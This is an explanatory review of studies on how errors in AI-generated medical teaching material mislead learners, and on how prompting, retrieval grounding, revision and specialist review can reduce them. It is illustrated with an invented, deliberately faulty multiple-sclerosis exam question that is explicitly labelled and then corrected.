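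Xu, Hu and colleagues therefore gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right, and their share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors. That label also includes people who did not know the answers to the images the AI got wrong, so it partly measures knowledge. Even so, this is the only one of the three studies that gave people at different stages of training the same task.

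With GPT-4V's explanations, the share of deferential doctors was also 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis than when they saw it afterward. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department, quotes him as saying that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced user it may become "part of the evidence that convinces them."

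The students in Wuhan chose an answer before they saw any advice, which was the safer order in the skin study, but wrong explanations still swayed them. Students whose first choice was right lost the most points. However, they kept more points on the right drug than students whose first choice was wrong (21.3 against 3.6), so their knowledge partly protected them.

A medical student has more knowledge than a layperson to check an explanation against, but often not in the specialty the text covers. Many would be little better able to judge a recommendation of chemotherapy for a POLE-mutated tumour than a layperson would be to judge a statement about irregular borders.

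### Do correct explanations help?

The three studies disagree about whether correct explanations help. Teng and colleagues found no significant benefit, and they conclude that false explanations harm novices more, and more reliably, than correct ones help them. Khanna and colleagues found a clear benefit, and laypeople in the skin study gained more from explanations by GPT-4V than from any other kind of help. In a randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with help from a language model diagnosed joint and immune diseases more accurately than students without it, and more accurately than the model alone.

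Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Each group in Teng's trial gave 925 answers. The two-point gain would have a margin of error of about four points even if those answers were independent, and the real margin is wider because each student answered 25 questions. A true gain of six points, like the one in Wuhan, would fit this result.

The baselines also differ. Teng's was students with no AI, and Wuhan's was students who had already seen a recommendation. The correct explanations in Teng's trial may also have pointed to an answer less directly than the misleading ones, even though they matched in length and format. That would explain why misleading text led students to one option 64% of the time, while students given correct text were still wrong on 77% of the questions.

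Alternatively, the students may not have known enough to use a correct explanation of a question about patients. In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that learners given ready-made answers may end up with shallower knowledge because they do less of the thinking themselves.

These experiments compared correct text with incorrect text. None used the faults that specialists most often find in generated teaching material, such as a missing exception or an outdated rule. Students might be less misled by a statement that is true for most patients, or they might accept it more readily because nothing in it looks odd.

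### What stays after the text has gone

To find out whether a false explanation has a lasting effect, researchers have to test people again without the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don't Be Fooled* with 160 people, recruited online in August 2024, who classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian.

Participants first classified six buildings by style without help. Each group then classified 12 more with a different level of help: none, GPT-4o's answer, its answer with a correct explanation, or its answer with an incorrect explanation. Finally, all participants classified six new buildings without help. GPT-4o's answer was always right, but the incorrect explanations described features of another style, chosen so that looking at the picture would not reveal the error.

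Incorrect explanations significantly lowered people's accuracy once they had to work alone. They also lowered accuracy while the AI was helping, and people who had read them described the three styles less well afterwards, even though the correct descriptions had been one click away throughout the assisted part.

This experiment comes closest to the situation of a student who learns from a flawed explanation, but the two still differ considerably. The whole session took about 15 minutes on average, so the later effects were measured after only a few minutes. Each group had 40 people, and the final test had six pictures, so one mistake changed a person's score by 17 percentage points. The participants had no training in architecture and no later lecture or exam that might have corrected their mistakes.

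Other research suggests that later teaching might not fully remove the error. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological studies in which the effects of misinformation persisted after attempts to correct it. They also cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which people doing a medical diagnosis task picked up a faulty AI's error patterns and became worse at the task themselves.

No trial appears to have taught medical trainees with flawed AI text and then tested them without AI days or weeks later. One of the nearest designs is *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a pilot exercise in which second-year students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they used a chatbot on a case.

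In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read 112 sets of breast X-rays alone, then read them again four weeks later with a program that marks suspicious areas. They could see their own first answers. The residents changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, and they agreed somewhat more often with two expert radiologists. Because they had the program's help during the second reading, the study measured assisted decisions. A third reading without the program could have shown whether the residents had learned anything, correct or incorrect.

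Real study also differs from all of these experiments in that students meet the same topic many times, and each time may correct a false belief or strengthen it. An error that often leads to the wrong answer will soon lose the student marks, but one that rarely does, like the outdated rule on multiple sclerosis, may go uncorrected. This suggests that lost nuance may last longer than a plain mistake, but nobody has tested it.

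### A year of supervised use

The most favourable long-term evidence comes from Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*. They followed 372 medical students in China through 12 months of hospital placements, in which the students used AI diagnostic tools under the supervision of senior doctors. The students filled in questionnaires at the start, after six months and after a year about their use of the tools, their understanding of AI ("AI literacy") and their critical thinking about medical problems.

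Average critical thinking scores rose by about 0.8 of a standard deviation over the year. Students who used the tools more at the start had higher scores at the end, after adjusting for their starting scores. One standard deviation more use was associated with an increase of 0.24 in critical thinking. Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of this link to better understanding of AI, although their coefficients (0.142 out of 0.237) give 60%.

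All three measures were self-reported. Students who become more confident may rate their own thinking more highly without thinking any better, and in Teng's trial confidence rose but accuracy did not. The study also had no group that trained without AI, and a year on the wards should improve anyone's reasoning. Students who choose to use new tools may differ from the others in ways the questionnaires did not measure.

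The tools were also different. According to Ong and colleagues, they were programs that interpret scans and decision aids built into patient records. The students were not learning from generated cases or explanations, and the study did not record how often the tools were wrong. It therefore shows that students' confidence in their own reasoning can grow while they use AI under supervision, but it has little bearing on how flawed teaching material affects learners.

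Ong and colleagues see no contradiction between this survey and Teng's trial, because the students in the survey worked on real cases with a senior doctor there to question the AI's output, while those in the trial sat a test alone. This explanation is reasonable, but the studies also differed in the students' seniority, the type of AI, the length of time and the outcome, so they cannot show that supervision made the difference.

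Students who study alone with a chatbot are in a situation closer to the trial's. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* argues that students who understand AI poorly tend to judge an answer by how smooth, complete and confident it looks, but a wrong answer can have all of these qualities.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Medical educators have three terms for the lasting damage they fear. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, define them as follows:

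- Deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone already had. A neurologist who lets a program work out where the damage is may become slower or less accurate without it.
- Never-skilling is the failure to develop an essential skill at all. A student who has always asked a chatbot to locate the damage may never learn to reason from the signs.
- Mis-skilling is the reinforcement of wrong behaviour by an AI's errors or biases. A student who learns from generated notes that every high-risk endometrial cancer needs chemotherapy has learned something, and it is wrong.

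Accuracy matters most for mis-skilling. A program that never made a mistake could still cause deskilling and never-skilling, because both come from doing too little of the work oneself. More accurate models should therefore reduce mis-skilling, but could make the other two more likely if people rely on them more.

Deskilling means losing skills one already has, and Ong and colleagues cite recent reports warning of it among experienced clinicians after AI was introduced. A first-year student has few clinical skills to lose. Whether doctors lose skills when they use AI at work is also a separate question from whether generated teaching material contains errors.

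Never-skilling is the hardest to observe, because researchers would have to compare students who trained with AI to similar students who trained without it, and follow both groups until they should be competent. Surveys of heavy use cannot replace that comparison. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez collect many of these surveys and caution that they are not direct evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning. In one, 96% of medical students said that Glass AI, a diagnostic tool, had increased their confidence. Given the results of Teng's trial, their diagnoses could have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

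Ong and colleagues recall similar fears about calculators in schools in the 1960s, which proved unfounded because schools adapted and put more weight on higher-order reasoning. They doubt the comparison is reassuring, because calculators only did arithmetic, while AI now does some of the judging and interpreting that make up clinical expertise.

Researchers have shown parts of the mis-skilling process in different groups. Misleading text leads medical students to wrong answers and makes them more confident while the text is in front of them. False explanations leave laypeople worse at recognising buildings a few minutes later. Nobody has yet followed one group of medical trainees from reading a flawed text to making a mistake on their own weeks later.

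### Effects on patients

No study appears to link flawed AI-written teaching material to patient outcomes. Such a link would be hard to detect because a student may read a faulty case in the second year and treat patients independently only many years later. In between, lectures, exams and senior colleagues provide many chances to correct the error. If the doctor still makes a mistake, the case is only one of many possible causes.

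The available figures for harm come from other kinds of study. Longwell and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, asked doctors to judge what could happen if someone acted on a model's answer. Cîrlig and colleagues compared the residents' readings with those of experts, not with confirmed cancers. Khanna and colleagues estimate that requiring explanations for all AI advice would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, but this assumes 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 for each error. Its accuracy figures come from students answering test-bank questions, with no patients involved.

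## Which ways of producing and checking material reduce the errors?

Before a generated question reaches a class, a teacher writes a request, may give the model a source document, asks for revisions and may send the result to a specialist. Students can then check some of it themselves. Each step can remove some kinds of error and leave others.

The following question is invented, not the output of any model. A teacher might get something like it by asking only for a multiple-choice question on diagnosing multiple sclerosis:

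> A 29-year-old woman has recovered from several weeks of numbness and weakness in her legs. MRI shows lesions around the ventricles, next to the cortex, in the brainstem and in the spinal cord. None takes up the contrast dye. What is the diagnosis?
>
> - A: Multiple sclerosis
> - B: Clinically isolated syndrome
> - C: Migraine
> - D: Parkinson's disease
>
> Answer: B. Multiple sclerosis always requires dissemination in time, which this patient does not have. Oligoclonal bands, antibodies found in the blood but not the spinal fluid, can take its place, as the Larkmoor Registry showed in 2021.

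It has five faults:

- The answer is outdated. It follows the 2017 McDonald criteria, not the 2024 revision.
- The stem omits how fast the symptoms came on and whether her doctors found a better explanation. The 2024 criteria depend on both.
- The description of oligoclonal bands is false, because they appear in the spinal fluid and not in the blood.
- The Larkmoor Registry is a hallucination.
- Migraine and Parkinson's disease are weak distractors that few students would choose for this patient.

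### Naming the learner, the patient and the guideline

*Accelerating medical education with ChatGPT*, a 2023 guide, shows how much ChatGPT's output depends on the prompt. When asked only to create a case scenario, it wrote about a job interview. When asked for a case on medical professionalism, it wrote about a patient who wanted more pain medication. A third prompt named a set of competencies published by the AAMC, but ChatGPT lacked information about them.

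The same can happen with a guideline. A prompt that asks for "the 2024 McDonald criteria" names the criteria but does not supply them. Guan and colleagues found that models do not reliably link a recommendation to its date, so a model could write the old criteria under the new name.

A better request for this question might be:

> Write a single-best-answer question for fourth-year medical students on diagnosing multiple sclerosis in an adult under 50 after a first typical attack. Use the 2024 revision of the McDonald criteria and name it in the question. Base each wrong option on a mistake a student at this level might make.

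The age limit matters because the criteria call for more caution in people aged 50 or over. The last instruction addresses the weak distractors. Asking for a typical attack should lead the model to describe how the symptoms began.

Some tools prompt teachers for these details. *From prompt to platform* (2025) describes a customised version of ChatGPT for writing simulation scenarios. The teacher enters the type of case, the learners and the learning objectives, and the tool then writes one short section at a time so that the teacher can correct each before it continues. The AAMC hosts a medical teacher's guide, *AI-Enhanced Medical Education Content Creation Framework*, which includes a prompt template with a field for the audience. The worked example is a prompt for notes on tumours for first-year students who have finished cell biology and are new to the subject.

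These guides describe good practice but did not measure whether it reduces errors. Other results suggest that a precise request is not enough to prevent errors. Li and colleagues specified the topic, difficulty and type of thinking for every epilepsy question, and the models still wrote wrong answer keys.

### Giving the model a source

Grounding means giving the model trusted documents to write from. The simplest way is to paste the relevant pages into the prompt. When there are too many documents for that, retrieval-augmented generation finds the relevant parts automatically:

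1. A program splits the documents into short passages.
2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar topics get similar numbers.
3. It converts the request in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to it.
4. It adds these passages to the prompt.
5. The model writes by predicting the next piece of text, as usual, but the facts in the passages are now much more likely to appear.

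Few researchers have given models source texts when using them to write teaching cases. Zouakia and colleagues reviewed 72 studies and found only seven that gave the model textbook chapters or guidelines.

The highest accuracy ratings come from Ananthanarayanan's *Generating Medical Diagnostic Scenarios with LLM-Based Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2025). In its pipeline, a program retrieves medical knowledge, a GPT-3.5 model writes a diagnostic case from it, and an AI critic then comments on the case to help the model improve it. The cases scored between 9.59 and 10.0 out of 10 for medical accuracy, which is surprisingly high for such an old model.

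However, the ratings are hard to interpret. Zouakia and colleagues class them as expert review but list the number of experts and the number of cases as unspecified. People also edited some of the output, so the scores may partly reflect human corrections. Ananthanarayanan did not compare the cases with others written without retrieval or without the critic, so the study cannot show whether either helped.

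Shultz, DiDomenico and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method to write pharmacy exam questions. They gave a customised GPT-4 chapters from a pharmacotherapy textbook and the question-writing rules of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which produces US licensing exams. Up to ten experts reviewed the questions, and between 11 and 100 students answered them.

Zouakia and colleagues reported that the questions suited the learning objectives but were easier than teachers' questions and tended to test recall. The team dropped several because their scenarios were unrealistic. The experts judged how well the questions fitted the course and exam, but the review lists no separate rating of clinical accuracy. The study is therefore evidence that grounding can produce a usable exam, but it does not show how many errors grounding prevents.

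*Generating synthetic patient vignettes from real medical texts* (2026) describes grounding cases in a real patient's story and the diagnosis the family doctor first suspected. This may make cases more realistic than grounding them in a textbook chapter, which supplies facts about drugs but not a believable patient. The doctor's first suspicion can be wrong, so a teacher would still have to check the diagnosis.

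Another study by the review's team provides the most direct evidence for grounding teaching material in reference documents. It compared three set-ups of GPT-4o for writing practical exam stations on digital health, and found that combining reference documents with a structured prompt improved the quality of the stations.

### When the search finds the wrong passage

Retrieval helps only if it finds useful passages. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined each stage of the process for 200 questions, some from patients and some in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and a small Llama model answered every question with and without retrieval.

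On average, only 21.8% of the 16 passages that the search ranked highest for each question were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Retrieval lowered factual accuracy by up to 6.0 percentage points and completeness by up to 5.3. Answers that cited irrelevant passages tended to be less accurate, and answers that lacked supporting evidence or did not cite it tended to be less complete.

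The researchers then improved the search in two ways. They had a model reason about the question first, which produced better search terms, and used a filter trained on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. The improved version beat ordinary retrieval with all nine models they tested. But the gain over no retrieval generally shrank as the models got better, and the two strongest models gained nothing.

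These tests measured question answering, so their results may not apply fully to writing. They also tested automatic search rather than giving the model the right document. When Zeng and colleagues included the new guideline text in the prompt, the best model recognised nearly all of the changes. A teacher who knows which guideline applies can therefore paste in the relevant pages and avoid the search.

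An outdated passage can do more harm than an irrelevant one. The 2017 and 2024 McDonald criteria use many of the same words, so a search based on meaning would rate them as almost equally close to a question about diagnosing multiple sclerosis. If the collection contains both, the program may pick the old version and give an outdated answer with a genuine reference, which is more convincing than an invented one. Removing old editions from the collection prevents this, but it has to be done whenever a guideline changes.

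Suppose the teacher pastes the 2024 criteria into the prompt for the question about the 29-year-old woman. The model should change the answer to A and cite the criteria instead of the Larkmoor Registry. But the new explanation might read, "Lesions in at least four regions are enough to diagnose multiple sclerosis." This overgeneralises, because the rule applies only after a typical attack with no better explanation. Adding the criteria would have corrected the answer but introduced a different fault. Zeng and colleagues similarly found incomplete answers even when models had the right text.

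### Asking for revisions

A teacher can have a model criticise and rewrite its own draft, a method used in five of the studies reviewed by Zouakia and colleagues. Qingquan, Feng and Bin (2025) used it with a GPT-4 model to write scenarios for students from several health professions who train together. The repeatedly refined scenarios were better than those from a single prompt, and as good as or better than those written by clinical teachers.

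This comparison covered the scenarios' fit with the learning objectives, realism, difficulty and ability to engage students. The review does not list clinical accuracy among the criteria and reports the number of experts as unspecified. Refinement may therefore make a case more engaging and realistic without making it more correct.

Experts can also criticise the material and have the model rewrite it. Coşkun, Kıyak and Budakoğlu (2025) had experts pick out vignettes that were too vague or unsuitable for teaching, and ChatGPT then wrote new versions. In their randomised trial, 74 students gave these vignettes about the same ratings as human-written ones on ten statements. But only six of ChatGPT's 15 multiple-choice questions separated strong students from weak ones acceptably.

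Bantidos and colleagues followed a stricter procedure in their randomised study of virtual cardiology patients. In September 2025, GPT-5 wrote an interactive case about a heart attack, based on a named 2023 European guideline. Professors of cardiology and emergency medicine reviewed the order of events, the decisions, the answer options and the feedback. They could not edit the text, so the team sent their comments to GPT-5 as further prompts. The professors then reviewed the case again, which matters because a model can introduce a new mistake while correcting an old one.

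The 67 students who worked through this case rated its realism 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.81 from 64 others who worked through a case written by clinicians. The first group also rated their case less mentally demanding. Nobody independently rated the accuracy of the finished cases, so the study's only evidence for the procedure is the students' ratings.

A model's criticism can also be wrong, as the many false alarms in the MedFact test showed. It is safer to give the model a narrower task, such as listing every statement that the pasted criteria do not support. For the example question, this should catch the false description of oligoclonal bands if it is still there. It could also catch the overgeneralised rule, because the criteria include the missing conditions.

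Facts missing from the stem are harder for a model to detect because no sentence in the stem contradicts the criteria. The model would have to infer that the answer depends on those facts.

### What a specialist should look for

Zouakia and colleagues propose a minimum set of criteria for reviewing generated cases: clinical accuracy and agreement with current guidelines, realism, fit with learning objectives, structure, teaching quality and safety. The set has no separate criterion for completeness, although the studies they reviewed reported omissions more often than any other fault.

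*Evaluating AI Output*, a teaching module from the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine, scores answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness, conciseness and appropriateness. Its example is an answer about nephrotic syndrome in children, a kidney disorder that causes heavy protein loss. The answer gives diabetic kidney disease as the cause, although the usual cause in children is minimal change disease, and does not make clear that steroids are the first treatment. It scores 2 for accuracy and 3 for completeness, but 5 for clarity. The six scores add up to 21 out of 30, which would look acceptable to anyone who saw only the total.

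The module then gives a better prompt, which tells the model to focus on causes such as minimal change disease and to state when a biopsy is necessary. Only someone who already knows the subject could write that prompt or answer the module's question "Is anything important missing?"

Specialists can make the search for omissions and outdated statements more concrete by working through a few tasks:

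- Before reading the text, write down what would change the answer, such as tumour stage, molecular group, kidney function or speed of onset. Then look for each item in the text.
- Answer the question without looking at the key, and note every fact you had to assume.
- Find the current edition of each guideline, staging system or set of criteria, and check whether the rule has changed or been withdrawn.
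- For each trial, compare the people who took part with the patient in the case.
- Change one detail of the patient, such as age, and check whether the explanation would still lead a student to the right answer.

Writing the list first gives the reviewer something to compare the text with. Having something to compare helped the radiology trainees notice diagnoses that ChatGPT-4o had left out. The third task overlaps with the AAMC guide, which tells teachers to check doses, diagnostic criteria and treatment protocols against authoritative sources and current guidelines. Nobody has tested the five tasks together, so their effect on the number of missed errors is unknown.

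A neurologist who answered the example question without the key would have to assume that the woman had no infection and no other disease that could explain the lesions. This is an important gap, since scans in other diseases can also meet the criteria. After the neurologist's corrections, the question might read:

> A 29-year-old woman develops numbness and weakness in her legs over three days and recovers over several weeks. She had no fever or infection and has had no other neurological symptoms. Two months later, an MRI scan shows typical lesions around the ventricles, next to the cortex, in the brainstem and in the spinal cord. None takes up the contrast dye, and her doctors have found no better explanation. What is the diagnosis under the 2024 McDonald criteria?
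>
> - A: Multiple sclerosis
> - B: Clinically isolated syndrome
> - C: Guillain-Barré syndrome
> - D: Spinal cord stroke
>
> Answer: A. After a typical attack with no better explanation, typical lesions in at least four of the five regions are enough for the diagnosis. Under the 2017 criteria, the answer would have been B.

Each distractor now corresponds to a mistake. Students who choose B are using the old criteria, those who choose C have overlooked the lesions in the brain and spinal cord, and those who choose D have ignored the gradual onset.

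### Teaching students to check

A student who gets the first version of the question straight from a chat program has no teacher or neurologist to correct it. Harvard Macy Institute's *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors* describes a course in which learners fill in a verification table. For each claim, they record its source, the type of source and whether it supports the claim. A shortened table for the first explanation might look like this:

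| Claim | Source given | What the student finds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis always requires dissemination in time | None | True until the 2024 revision, which made exceptions |
| Oligoclonal bands are in the blood but not the spinal fluid | None | False, the reverse is true |
| Oligoclonal bands can take the place of dissemination in time | Larkmoor Registry, 2021 | Correct, but the registry does not exist |

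The table would catch the outdated rule only if the student opened a current source. It would not catch the facts missing from the stem, because they are not claims.

The same course has learners run a prompt in several AI systems and change details such as the patient's age, sex or race to see whether the advice changes. The exercise is meant to reveal bias, but it could also expose some omissions. If a student changed the woman's age to 55 and the explanation stayed the same, the student would have a reason to look up whether age matters.

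In *Evaluating AI Outputs*, a 2025 training session hosted by the AAMC, Punt and Shaltry also advise running a prompt in two or three models. But Vladika and colleagues found that different models can share the same outdated knowledge, so agreement between models is little protection against an outdated rule. Punt and Shaltry's advice to compare each claim with two trusted sources and check the sources' publication dates is more useful here.

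Teachers can also warn students that AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. The first involved 175 university students, and the other two involved 198 and 243 adults recruited online. Participants pretended to be doctors and looked for a fictitious disease, Lindsay syndrome, in pictures of tissue. For some participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest, if it had more light cells than dark ones.

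Participants judged 60 samples while a simulated AI recommended an answer for each. It gave the right answer for 50 and the wrong answer for all ten that had a particular mix of cells. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misjudged the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it switched off |
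|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings help, but the evidence is mixed. In the first, students told about the 20% error rate did significantly better than those told nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" wordings was not significant. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while AI advice was available, and people who had the advice made about eight times as many errors as people who did not.

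The warning may have done more for what people learned. In the third experiment, once the AI was off, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never seen its advice, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only weak evidence that the warning helped.

These participants could check every recommendation by looking at the picture, but a student who reads a false rule about multiple sclerosis has to open another source to check it. Even in the simple task, the students in the first experiment who had no information followed the AI's bad advice most often, although they estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. Warning students about errors is therefore no substitute for checking the claims.

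### Whether the checking is worth the time

Some teachers will object that people make mistakes too, and that a thorough review may take longer than writing the material from scratch.

The first objection has some support. In the radiotherapy test by Mohammed and colleagues, published answer keys contained errors, and human-written cases also go out of date. *Using ChatGPT in Psychiatry to Design Script Concordance Tests* (2024) found no significant differences between ChatGPT's and specialists' versions of these tests, which ask how a new finding should change a doctor's thinking. The two sets had similar strengths and weaknesses. However, Dal's panel found errors in the generated exam but none in the surgeon's. Generated material should meet the same standard as human-written material, so it should receive at least the same review.

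The second objection is harder to assess because few researchers have measured how long the material takes to produce. In the review by Zouakia and colleagues, five of the 62 studies that evaluated their material recorded this time. The AAMC guide argues that editing a draft is more efficient than creating material, but gives no measurements.

In a 2023 study by Cheung, Lau and colleagues, ChatGPT produced 50 exam questions in 20 minutes 25 seconds, while human writers took 211 minutes 33 seconds. Overall quality was broadly similar, although the ChatGPT questions were less relevant. The time saved would allow about 3.8 minutes of review per question.

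If a teacher rejects 24 of every 100 generated questions, getting 50 acceptable ones takes 66 drafts, which ChatGPT can generate in about 27 minutes. Generating and reviewing the questions is then faster than writing them by hand only if review takes less than about 2.8 minutes per draft. A specialist who has to look up the current criteria may well need longer.

The comparison changes if a colleague also reviews the human-written questions. If every question in both sets gets the same review time and the teacher keeps all the human-written ones, the generated set is quicker as long as each review takes less than about 11.5 minutes. Neither estimate includes rewriting time, which could be considerable because most of the generated epilepsy questions needed substantial revision.

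The cardiology study is one of the few to report the time taken with expert review included. The GPT-5 case took about half a day, and the clinicians' case took a weekend day and two afternoons. The researchers estimated these times afterwards and did not count the hours each person worked. The two professors who reviewed the GPT-5 case had also helped to write the clinicians' case, and both cases followed the same plan, so some of the thinking may already have been done.

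A general teacher can use a language model to draft material on multiple sclerosis in seconds, but finding what the draft leaves out takes a neurologist. A school can generate 50 questions in half an hour even if it has no neurologist with time to check them.
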